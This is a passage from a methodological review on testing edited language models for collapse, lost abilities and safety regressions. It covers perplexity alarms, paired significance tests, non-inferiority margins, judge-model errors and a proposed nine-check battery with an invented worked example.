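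### Can perplexity replace the benchmarks?

Running many benchmarks after every edit is slow. Yang and colleagues suggest using perplexity as an early warning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an existing text. For a text with *T* tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t\mid w_{<t})\right)$$

where *p*(*w<sub>t</sub>* | *w*<sub><*t*</sub>) is the probability that the model gives to token *w<sub>t</sub>* after reading the tokens before it. If a model gave every token a probability of 1/20, its perplexity would be 20. Lower is better.

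The researchers computed perplexity on English sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages. They produced edited versions of GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B with 23 levels of perplexity each, and found that task scores generally fell as perplexity rose. They then treated a model as collapsed if its perplexity was above 1,000.

One ROME edit was enough to push each of the three models past that threshold. In the worst case for GPT-2 XL, perplexity rose from 68 to about 180,000. Assigning equal probability to all 50,257 of the model's tokens would give a perplexity of 50,257, so the edited model predicted ordinary English worse than chance. Its LAMBADA score fell from 44.6% to zero.

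ROME rarely caused a collapse. It did so on 85 CounterFact edits with GPT-J, 77 with GPT-2 XL and 21 with Llama-2-7B. If the runs covered all 21,919 records, the rate for GPT-J was about 0.4%, and a random sample of 100 edits would have only a 32% chance of including at least one such edit. An average over a few hundred edits can easily hide these collapses.

In the dangerous edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". With Llama-2, it was usually a name ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr." Testers can therefore look for these cases deliberately. Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 new edits with single-word subjects, and 469 of them made GPT-2 XL collapse when applied alone with ROME. These make up the HardEdit test set.

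The researchers also applied the 107 difficult CounterFact edits in sequence. With almost every pairing of method and model, the model collapsed within 60 edits. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL was an exception, with a final perplexity of only 73, but just 23 of the 107 edits succeeded. Ability scores, like preservation scores, therefore need to be reported alongside edit success.

#### What does perplexity miss?

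Perplexity is good for detecting a model that can no longer write, but less reliable for detecting partial damage. The MEMIT-edited Llama-2-7B that nearly stopped answering Natural Questions had a perplexity of 99.8, far below the warning threshold of 1,000. Yang and colleagues describe both ROME and MEMIT as preserving the model's capabilities on ordinary edits. That is fair for ROME, which lowered the model's Natural Questions score only from 18.6% to 17.3%, but not for MEMIT.

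An alarm based on the increase over the unedited model's perplexity would have worked better here. That perplexity was 37.3, so the unedited model gave each token of the test text about 2.7 times as much probability, on geometric average, as the edited model did. An increase that large is a good reason to run the full benchmarks, though a small one doesn't justify skipping them.

A model can also make serious mistakes in fluent text, such as giving a wrong answer ("The answer is 306"), making a biased remark or writing dangerous instructions. Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences measures how well a model predicts those sentences, not what it writes when asked a question. It also gives little information about code or other languages unless the test text includes them.

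### Do newer methods avoid the damage?

The methods that collapsed in 2024 are no longer the best available. Li and Chu tested newer methods on Llama-3-8B, including their own AdaEdit, which removes redundant parts of each weight change before adding it to the model. The table shows scores in percent after 5,000 edits.

| Task | No edit | AlphaEdit | AdaEdit | ROME, MEMIT and PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
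| MMLU | 69.3 | 65.2 | 66.2 | 0 |
| BBH | 64.2 | 62.2 | 62.0 | 0 |
| GSM8K | 57.4 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.3 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 0 |
| TriviaQA | 76.3 | 72.3 | 71.6 | 0 |

The two newer methods, AlphaEdit and AdaEdit, kept most of the model's ability at a point where ROME, MEMIT and PRUNE had destroyed it. The model still lost 2 to 6 points with AlphaEdit and 2 to 5 with AdaEdit. AdaEdit did better on three tasks and AlphaEdit on two. Li and Chu were testing their own method, and they used only one model.

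MEND has the highest MMLU score in the same experiment, 68.8% after 5,000 edits, but this result probably comes from a different set-up than the paper's separate test with 3,000 edits. In that test, MEND's edit success on CounterFact was 13.6%, barely above the unedited model's 10.3%. Its preservation score fell from 88.7% to 12.6%, and its text became far more repetitive. A model that damaged is very unlikely to keep its MMLU score after another 2,000 edits.

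AlphaEdit's remaining losses may come partly from basing its protection on a limited sample of keys. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that part of each edit leaks into other knowledge and that these leaks accumulate. BetaEdit, another 2026 method, includes measurements of this leakage. EvoEdit updates the protected directions as edits accumulate, and LOKI applies similar constraints to long sequences of edits without a separate memory. Reducing leakage should help preserve ability, but measuring how much requires tasks such as GSM8K.

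### Does an edited model still behave safely?

Safety training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones, treat groups of people fairly and avoid repeating falsehoods. An edit could weaken any of these behaviours without lowering the model's MMLU score.

Li and colleagues used two tests that cover a small part of this behaviour. TruthfulQA, which they used in multiple-choice form, contains questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups, and the model has to classify each as toxic or not. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B-Instruct in percent, with MMLU for comparison.

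| Edits | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 39.2 | 49.0 |
| 20 with ROME | 53.1 | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| 50 with ROME | 41.2 | 26.4 | 45.0 |
| 100 with ROME | 18.8 | 28.3 | 52.5 |
| 50 with MEMIT | 53.3 | 38.1 | 47.7 |
| 100 with MEMIT | 0.0 | 23.5 | 58.4 |

The researchers conclude that even dozens of edits can compromise safety. After 50 ROME edits, the TruthfulQA score fell substantially, but the MMLU score fell by almost as much, so the model may simply have become worse at answering questions. After 50 MEMIT edits, both safety scores changed by less than 1.5 points.

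The model with the highest ToxiGen score could no longer answer any MMLU questions. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that such increases come from the disruption of the model's knowledge. Mistral-7B scored 56.67% on ToxiGen after 100 ROME edits, and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 43.33% after 50 PMET edits. Both models had collapsed or nearly collapsed by then. Their scores add up to exactly 100%, which suggests, more specifically, that one model called every statement toxic and the other called every statement harmless. The unedited models scored between 42% and 52% on this two-way choice, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the test could hardly have detected a loss.

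Neither the two benchmarks nor the other studies of general ability described above test whether models refuse dangerous requests or write biased text themselves. Two papers from 2024 are starting points for such tests. *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, by Hazra and colleagues, covers unsafe answers after editing, and *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, by Halevy and colleagues, covers bias. There is much less evidence on safety than on general ability, and a good MMLU score cannot substitute for safety tests.

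#### Refusals

A refusal test needs pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. The model should refuse the harmful request and fulfil the harmless one. If the test included only harmful requests, a model that refuses everything would pass. For the Darrieux edit, one pair might be a request for an abusive message to a fan of Danielle Darrieux and a request for a harsh review of one of her films. Other pairs should be unrelated to the edit.

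Safety tests need to count incoherent answers separately, because these answers can lower the rate of harmful compliance without the model becoming safer. In an invented example, a model complies with 5 of 100 harmful requests before editing and refuses the other 95. After editing, it complies with 3, refuses 57 and answers 40 with gibberish. The rate of harmful compliance has fallen from 5% to 3%, but among coherent answers it is still 5% (3 of 60).

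The tester should use the same system prompt and chat template in both runs, because safety training depends on the format of a conversation. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" is a poor way to score refusals, since a model can apologise and then comply. A judge model can classify the answers instead, after the usual check against human ratings. If users will receive randomly sampled answers, the test should include several samples per request, because one refusal does not show that the model always refuses.

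#### Bias and truthfulness

For bias, the tester can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as two identical job applications from people of different nationalities. If *a* and *b* are the rates of favourable answers for the two groups before the edit, and *a′* and *b′* are the rates afterwards, the change in the gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}}=(a'-b')-(a-b)$$

As an invented example, if one group's score falls from 80% to 76% and the other's from 78% to 64%, the gap between them grows by 10 points, from 2 to 12. Reporting only the average drop of 9 points would hide this difference. The groups should include people linked to the edit's old and new answers, since an edit to Darrieux's mother tongue may disturb what the model associates with French speakers.

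Truthfulness tests should have the model write its own answers as well as choose from a list, because a model can pick the right option and still repeat a misconception when it writes freely. If an edit is deliberately false, as in CounterFact, questions that depend on it belong in a separate group here too. A model that says Danielle Darrieux grew up speaking English has followed the edit, but if it also says she was born in London, it has made a false claim that wasn't part of the edit.

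## How large must a loss be before it counts as a regression?

A regression is a loss, caused by the edit, of something the model did correctly before. A model with an MMLU score of zero has clearly collapsed, but smaller losses, such as the 2 to 6 points Llama-3-8B lost after 5,000 AlphaEdit edits, are harder to judge because scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the edit. A tester has to separate losses caused by the edit from chance variation, then decide how large a loss is acceptable.

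Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions outside an edit's scope, before and after the edit, and accuracy falls from 70% to 68%.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 260 | 300 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

A flip is a question whose result changes after the edit. This edit caused 60 flips from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, but the difference between the two averages reflects only the net loss of 20 correct answers. The averages would be the same if the model had lost 20 correct answers and gained none, or lost 300 and gained 280.

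### Where does flip counting come from?

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) counts flips when a new image classifier replaces an old one. People will notice if their photo software starts mislabeling pictures it used to label correctly, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. The paper's main measure, the negative flip rate, is the share of all items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In the example, it is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.

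The researchers compared two image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found the same effect in BERT models trained for language tasks. On four tasks, changing only the random seed turned 2.3% to 4.2% of items from right to wrong. Average accuracy didn't change on the task with the highest rate.

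Later work extended this to larger language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports more right-to-wrong flips when a new model is only slightly better than the old one. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) covers compressed models, which store their weights with fewer bits. Their accuracy was mostly within 2 points of the original's, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, for models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median flip rate was 12%, and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

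All these rates come from retrained or compressed models. A knowledge edit may cause more or fewer flips, so a tester has to count them.

### Could the loss be due to chance?

A different set of 1,000 questions would have produced slightly different scores. The simplest way to allow for this is to calculate the uncertainty of each score separately and combine the two:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times0.30}{1000}+\frac{0.68\times0.32}{1000}}\approx0.0207$$

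Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.1 points. With a measured loss of 2 points, the interval for the change in score runs from −6.1 to +2.1. It includes zero, so by this calculation the edit could easily have done no harm.

But the calculation treats the scores as if they came from different questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models question by question instead. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. If *b* is the number of answers lost, *c* the number gained and *N* the number of questions, the paired standard error is

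$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b+c}{N}-\left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2\right]}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0996}{1000}}\approx0.0100$$

The 95% interval is now −3.96 to −0.04 points, which is half as wide as before, without any extra questions. The unpaired method would need more than four times as many questions to get an interval this narrow.

McNemar's test uses only the flips. If the edit had no overall effect on accuracy, each flip would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss, and about 50 of the 100 flips would be losses. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

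$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40}=4.0$$

The statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time by chance alone, so this loss is just significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.046).

Other versions of the test give slightly different results. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies a correction that lowers the statistic to 3.61 (*p* = 0.057), so the result is no longer significant. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, calculate the coin-toss probability exactly and test only for losses. The chance of 60 or more losses in 100 fair tosses is 2.8%. A tester should therefore choose the version before seeing the results.

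The paired interval is unreliable when very few answers flip. With no flips, its width is zero, which would mean perfect certainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Bonett–Price interval for right-or-wrong data. This method adds one imaginary flip in each direction, so 300 questions without a flip give an interval of about ±0.9 points. In the running example, the Bonett–Price interval is almost the same as the paired interval.

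### Why is "no significant difference" not enough?

Suppose the tester had asked only 300 questions and found the same rates, with 18 answers lost and 12 gained. McNemar's statistic would be 1.2, far from significant, but the interval would run from −5.6 to +1.6 points. A paper could truthfully report no significant difference even though the model might have lost 5 points.

Even 1,000 questions are too few to detect a loss of 2 points reliably. If that were the true loss and 10% of answers flipped, the test would miss it almost half the time. To detect a loss of δ 80% of the time at the 5% level, Miller's formula for one answer per question requires

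$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{v}{\delta^2}$$

questions, where *v* is the variance of the difference on a single question, roughly equal to the flip rate. With a flip rate of 10%, detecting a 3-point loss takes about 870 questions and a 2-point loss about 1,960. Miller's own example arrives at 969 questions for 3 points, but it uses a variance of 1/9 where its assumptions give 1/12. The corrected figure is 727.

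#### Setting a margin in advance

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof, so the tester has to show that the loss is small. Before the test, the tester chooses the largest acceptable loss, called the margin. With a margin of 3 points, the edit passes only if the whole interval lies above −3. The edit in the example fails because its interval extends to −4.0. The best estimate is still a loss of 2 points, but the test can't rule out a loss of more than 3.

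The table adds three other possible results, all with a flip rate of 10%.

| Questions | Lost | Gained | 95% interval (points) | Significant loss? | Within a 3-point margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 18 | 12 | −5.6 to +1.6 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 60 | 40 | −4.0 to 0.0 | Yes, barely | Not shown |
| 5,000 | 300 | 200 | −2.9 to −1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 | 250 | 250 | −0.9 to +0.9 | No | Yes |

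In the third row, the loss is real but acceptable. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports results of this kind. McNemar's test found a difference between the languages for four models, but none of the differences exceeded 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's 10-point margin.

The tester has to set the margin before seeing the interval, because otherwise they could choose 4.5 points and pass the edit. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats a limit taken from the data as an exclusion bound. In the example, the tester may report that the data rule out a loss of more than 4 points, but not that the edit passed a test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises basing the margin on a practical requirement or a known level of noise instead of a round number. Singh audited 16 claims of equivalence and found none with a margin stated in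 advance.

Small losses can also add up over sequential edits. Ten edits that each lowered the score by 2 points would all fall within a generous margin if the tester compared the model only with its previous version. The tester should always compare the edited model with the original.

Singh calculated how many questions a test needs if the compressed model is really no worse. With a margin of 2 points and typical flip rates, MMLU needs 2,164 questions and GSM8K needs 1,184. Halving the margin quadruples these numbers. By Singh's formula, they give an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority, which is what an edit needs, if the tester uses a 90% interval. The chance of showing equivalence in both directions is only about 60%, although Singh gives it as 80%. Keeping the 80% chance for non-inferiority with the 95% interval used here requires about 27% more questions.

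A test needs many more questions when the true loss is close to the margin. If an edit truly lowered the score by 2 points, with a flip rate of 10%, the test would need about 7,800 questions for the edit to have an 80% chance of passing a 3-point margin.

### What if a test finds no failures?

An edited model might refuse all 300 harmful requests in a safety test. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. That chance is still 5% when

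$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.01$$

so the test can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%. For *n* tests without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, and getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. The two-sided exact interval in *evalci* is slightly more cautious and puts the limit for 300 tests at 1.2%.

The same arithmetic applies to edits that disable a model. About 0.4% of ROME edits to GPT-J did so, and at that rate a tester needs a random sample of about 770 edits to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

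These limits are valid only if the tests are independent and drawn at random from the situations that matter. Ten rewordings of each of 30 harmful requests provide less information than 300 independent tests, because rewordings of the same request tend to give similar results (the design effect). Deliberately difficult cases are better for finding failures, but their failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

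### What happens when there are many checks?

If an edit does no harm and a tester runs 20 independent checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of checks, so a loss counts only if its *p*-value is below 0.0025. Holm's correction sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and detects more real losses. *MuSeToM* (2026) applies it to 36 comparisons between people and language models.

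Both corrections make it easier to overlook damage. The loss in the running example, with a *p*-value of 0.046, would not be significant if it were one of 20 checks.

When an edit must pass every non-inferiority test, each added test makes a harmless edit more likely to be rejected. A harmless edit with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests would pass them all only about 1% of the time. Each test therefore needs enough examples to make a false rejection very unlikely. The tester doesn't need to correct for the number of tests, because adding tests doesn't make it easier for a harmful edit to pass them all.

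Combining all the questions into one test avoids running several tests, but it can hide a loss in one area. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with compressed weights on six benchmarks. The model lost 0.11 points over all the questions, which was not significant (*p* = 0.21). A test based on the benchmark with the clearest loss, adjusted for having picked the worst of six, gave *p* = 0.014. They recommend running both tests and a third that combines the benchmarks' *p*-values.

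Comparing editors with each other also adds many checks, since nine editors form 36 pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need paired tests and a correction for multiple comparisons.

### How much do a model's answers vary without an edit?

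Some flips occur even when nobody changes the model. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on 25,282 questions, with the same command and at temperature zero, and 1.3% of the results flipped. Changing the hardware or software that ran the model raised this to as much as 2.8%, while accuracy changed by no more than 0.14 points. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the sum and occasionally a word in the answer.

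Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls a repeat run of this kind a null test. For a knowledge edit, it shows how many answers to expect to flip because of the test set-up alone. Running the edited model again also helps, because an answer that is wrong in every run is more likely to be a real loss than one that is wrong in only some runs.

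Kübler and colleagues argue that a high flip rate alone is not evidence of damage. Two compressed versions of the same Llama model had similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second had lost accuracy (0.8 points). This is a good reason not to reject an edit for its flip rate alone. Still, a fact the model has lost remains lost even if the model gained another. Reading the 60 lost answers can show whether they have something in common. If most of them concern French actors after the Darrieux edit, chance is unlikely to explain the losses.

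Randomly sampled answers add much more noise. Asking each question several times and comparing its average score before and after the edit reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the variance of a model's score by a third, and four reduce it by half. More answers can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

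Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates the smallest difference that can be detected on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. It is about 11 points with an unpaired comparison, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with pairing and repeated answers.

Lowering the temperature also makes answers less variable, but Miller advises against doing it for that reason, because it changes the behaviour under test.

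### Can errors by a model judge hide a loss?

When another language model marks the answers, its mistakes affect the size of the loss. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity *q*<sub>1</sub>, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity *q*<sub>0</sub>, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the true accuracy is θ, the judge will on average report

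$$q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. In the running example, it would report accuracy of 69.0% before the edit and 67.6% after it, so the loss of 2 points would be measured as 1.4. With this judge, a margin of 3 points would allow a true loss of 4.3. The judge's errors shrink real losses even if its error rates stay the same. Kaplan argues that constant errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison, which is true when the model hasn't changed.

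The judge's error rates may change after the edit, because an edit can change how a model writes. If the judge rejected only 75% of the edited model's wrong answers, it would report a score of 69.2%, and the loss would look like a small gain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that even a modest remaining bias can reverse the result of a close comparison. The usual check against human ratings should therefore cover answers from both the original and edited models, so the tester can estimate the judge's error rates separately and correct each score.

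Fixed scoring rules can also mislead. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final number from a model's GSM8K answers, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. The running example is small enough that a person can read all 100 flips to find those caused by the scoring rule, and check a sample of the other 900 questions for losses the scorer missed.

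## What should a complete battery contain, and when should it be run?

No single test is enough to judge an edit, because a damaged model can do well on almost any one test. *KLOD* reports that after 3,000 CounterFact edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct models edited with two earlier methods, LocFT-BF and OVERTONE, gave the exact target on more than 99% of edit prompts in free generation. But they scored only about 42 on general capability, compared with 62 for what is presumably the unedited model.

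Testing paraphrases as well can still miss a large failure. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each new fact and simultaneously on pairs of better and worse answers to unrelated requests. Without the answer pairs, edit success fell only from 83.0% to 82.6% and paraphrase success from 80.0% to 74.5%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers or kept choosing the same kind of wrong answer.

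### The checks

The battery below covers one edit. For a batch, the tester applies the first four checks to every edit, or to a random sample of edits, and runs the others once on the edited model. The "prompted model" is the unedited model with the new fact in its prompt. Published results support all the choices except those marked with a dagger (†), which are based on judgement.

| Check | Failure it detects | Items | Scoring | Baseline | Accept if |
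|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | The edit did not work, or the model contradicts it | 10 sampled answers† | Free generation, human reader | Unedited model | All 10 answers give the target without contradiction† |
| Paraphrases | The edit fits one wording | 12 prompts, two of each of six types† | Free generation, judge checked against people | Prompted model | No failure where the prompted model passes† |
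| Contrast set | The target follows the subject's name everywhere | 30 prompts: negations, other facts about the subject, agreed consequences† | Free generation, judge checked against people | Prompted model for changed answers, unedited model for the others | No failure where the baseline passes† |
| Long passages | Contradictions in longer text | 10 passages† | Human reader | Prompted model | No more contradictory passages than the baseline† |
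| Nearby facts | The target spreads to similar subjects | 1,000 questions about neighbours and the new answer† | Right or wrong, with KL divergence as a warning | Unedited model | Whole interval above −2 points† |
| Random facts | General loss of knowledge | 1,000 questions† | Right or wrong | Unedited model | Whole interval above −2 points† |
| Perplexity | Collapse | 1,000 ordinary sentences† | Perplexity | Unedited model | Rise of less than 5%† |
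| General ability | Loss of skills | Five tasks, 1,000 questions each† | Each task's own scorer | Unedited model | Whole interval above −2 points for every task† |
| Safety | New harmful answers or needless refusals | 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless requests† | Judge checked against people, incoherent answers counted separately | Unedited model | Whole interval above −2 points for each half† |

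The tester accepts the edit only if it passes all nine checks. The evidence is strongest for the kinds of test and the scoring methods, except for safety, where there is little. Nearly all the numbers are judgement calls, and someone editing a medical assistant might reasonably choose stricter ones.

Sample sizes should depend on how many answers flip between right and wrong after the edit. If an edit does no harm and 2% of answers flip, 1,000 questions give it a 99% chance of passing with a 2-point margin. If 10% flip, the chance is only 52%, and raising it to 99% takes about 4,600 questions. A trial run with a different edit can estimate the flip rate.

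#### Why use two baselines?

UniEdit, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests edits from a wide range of subject areas. It shows how much of a score can be due to the unedited model. The table gives some of the results from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, in percent. IKE is a method that edits through the prompt, and generality corresponds to paraphrase success.

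| Method | Edit success | Generality | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| IKE | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

AlphaEdit's generality score of 55.1% is only 3 points higher than the unedited model's, so the edit accounts for little of it. IKE scores 89.5% with the fact in the prompt, which shows that the questions themselves are not the main obstacle.

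The prompted model is a poor standard for preservation, because the added text affects its other answers. IKE scored 80.8% on preservation here and 65.6% on zsRE after a single edit. The battery therefore compares the edited model's answers about facts outside the edit scope with the unedited model's answers.

#### Why score every task separately?

Jung and colleagues tested five general abilities after their full sequence of edits. Winogrande and ARC are multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, respectively, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. The figures are percentages.

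| Task | No edit | WISE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande | 74.8 | 73.8 | 71.6 |
| ARC | 80.2 | 77.8 | 77.2 |
| MathQA | 39.0 | 39.4 | 40.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 50.3 | 12.9 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | 53.2 | 20.9 | 48.1 |

With WISE, the model's scores on the three multiple-choice tasks hardly changed, but it lost most of its score on the two tasks that required written answers. At least two of the five tasks in the battery should therefore require written answers.

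AlphaEdit averages 60.5% over the five tasks, slightly above the unedited model's 59.5%, but three of its scores fell by 3 to 5 points. A large gain in reading offset those losses in the average, so the acceptance rule applies to each task rather than to the average.

### Order of work

The tester writes the items, correct answers, scoring rules and margins before the edit. Otherwise, they may be tempted to drop a question because the edited model got it wrong. Next, the tester runs the unedited model twice to record its answers and see how many change without an edit. Running the prompted model then exposes faulty paraphrases and contrast items while there is time to replace them.

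After the edit, the quick checks should come first, so that no time is spent running the slower ones on an edit that has already failed. The quick checks are the ten answers to the edit prompt, the perplexity, and 50 of the nearby facts. In the experiments on LightEdit, the method proposed in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing*, Llama-3.1-8B took about 0.2 seconds to give a short answer. At that speed, the 9,000 questions and requests in the last five checks would take half an hour, and maths solutions or longer passages would take much more time.

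The checks that take little compute can be enough to reject an edit, but not to accept one. If an edit ruined 5% of nearby facts, a random sample of 50 would contain at least one ruined fact 92% of the time. If it ruined 1%, the sample would contain none 61% of the time.

If the edit has not been rejected, the tester runs the remaining checks, then reads every failure from the first four checks, the flips from the others, and a sample of the passes. Some failures will turn out to be scoring errors. The tester can correct them, but must apply the same correction to the baseline and report it.

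#### Keeping some tests hidden

Whoever tunes the edit should see only about half of the test items, and none from at least one type of paraphrase. An editor can do well on the kind of data used to develop it and badly on other data. In the LightEdit experiments, RECIPE, an editor that learns to turn retrieved facts into prompts, averaged 94% across edit success, paraphrases and preservation on zsRE, but 55% on RippleEdits.

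Method papers don't always describe separate splits for tuning and testing. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026), in *LOKI*, tuned their editor on a training split for two datasets and tested it on a held-out split. For zsRE, they describe a search over candidate settings but no separate split.

Hidden items also lose their value with repeated use. An edit with a true loss of exactly 2 points has a 2.5% chance of passing one of the interval checks by luck. If a developer tries 20 such edits and the results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Once a developer has changed an edit because of its results on hidden items, the next attempt needs new hidden items.

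### A perfect score on the edit prompt, and a rejection

The results in this example are invented. A developer edits a model to say that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then runs the battery and gets the following results. "Baseline" is the model named in the battery table, and the intervals are for the change in percentage points.

| Check | Baseline | Edited model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
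| Edit prompt | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Pass |
| Paraphrases | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | Pass |
| Contrast set | 28 of 30 | 14 of 30 | **Fail** |
| Long passages without a contradiction | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | **Fail** |
| Nearby facts | 812 of 1,000 | 806 of 1,000 (−1.4 to +0.2) | Pass |
| Random facts | 704 of 1,000 | 702 of 1,000 (−0.9 to +0.5) | Pass |
| Perplexity | 12.4 | 12.5 | Pass |
| General ability, worst task | 640 of 1,000 | 634 of 1,000 (−1.5 to +0.3) | Pass |
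| Safety, worse half | 962 of 1,000 | 961 of 1,000 (−0.6 to +0.4) | Pass |

A paper using the three standard scores could report 100% edit success, 92% paraphrase success and almost no change in neighbouring facts. Both models fail on the same paraphrase, which is worded like an entry on a form, so the edit did not cause the failure.

The 14 new failures on the contrast set show the developer what went wrong. Ten concern other facts about Darrieux. For example, when asked for her profession, the model answers "English". The other four are negations. The model accepts "Her mother tongue is not English" as readily as "Her mother tongue is English". In the long passages, the model calls her an English actress in one paragraph and a French actress in the next.

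This pattern suggests the edit has tied "English" to her name instead of to her mother tongue. The developer could switch methods or fit the edit together with unrelated facts about the same subject, which Zhang and colleagues did with some success.

### When should the tester run the battery again?

#### After more edits

A test result applies only to the model as it was when it was tested. The table shows edit success on zsRE for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Eskandar and colleagues measured after different numbers of sequential edits. The last row gives AlphaEdit's preservation score. All figures are percentages.

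| Method | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99 | 61 | 8 | 3 |
| MEMIT | 99 | 68 | 3 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 99 | 92 | 90 | 76 |
| LOKI | 100 | 94 | 93 | 91 |
| AlphaEdit, preservation | 99 | 98 | 94 | 65 |

The four methods look almost the same after one edit, but by the tenth, MEMIT had lost a third of its edits. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments on GPT-J, it lasted for more than a thousand. A number of edits that is safe for one model therefore can't be assumed safe for another.

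The length of the new text also seems to matter. In a test where the edits replaced false sentences in biographies, the perplexity of a model edited with AlphaEdit on the new sentences was 5 after 100 edits and about 9,000 after 600. With short answers from zsRE, Jung and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's performance declined sharply only after about 3,000 edits.

A reasonable schedule is to run the quick checks every 10 edits up to 100, and every 100 edits after that. The full battery can be run after 10, 100 and 1,000 edits, then every 1,000 edits, and before any release. These intervals are based on judgement, and they should be shorter for long edits. Every run should retest a random sample of earlier edits, because the newest edit is the most likely to work.

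#### After several edits to one subject

If a developer corrects Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue and then her birthplace, the second edit may undo the first. CounterFact can hardly test this, because it averages 1.1 records per subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces S2RKE, a dataset built for this purpose, with 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects. Each subject has 3 to 13 records, with an average of 4.9.

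A pilot study with CounterFact data used MEMIT to make the same total number of edits to GPT-J, with one, two or three edits per subject. Edit success and paraphrase success fell as the number of edits per subject rose. The scores for neighbours and perplexity stayed the same, so a tester who looked only at side effects would have missed the problem.

They then tested six methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, repeating each test 30 times with different edits. ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when all the edits concerned one subject than when each concerned a different one. Fine-tuning, MEND and KN showed little difference, but they were also less effective to begin with.

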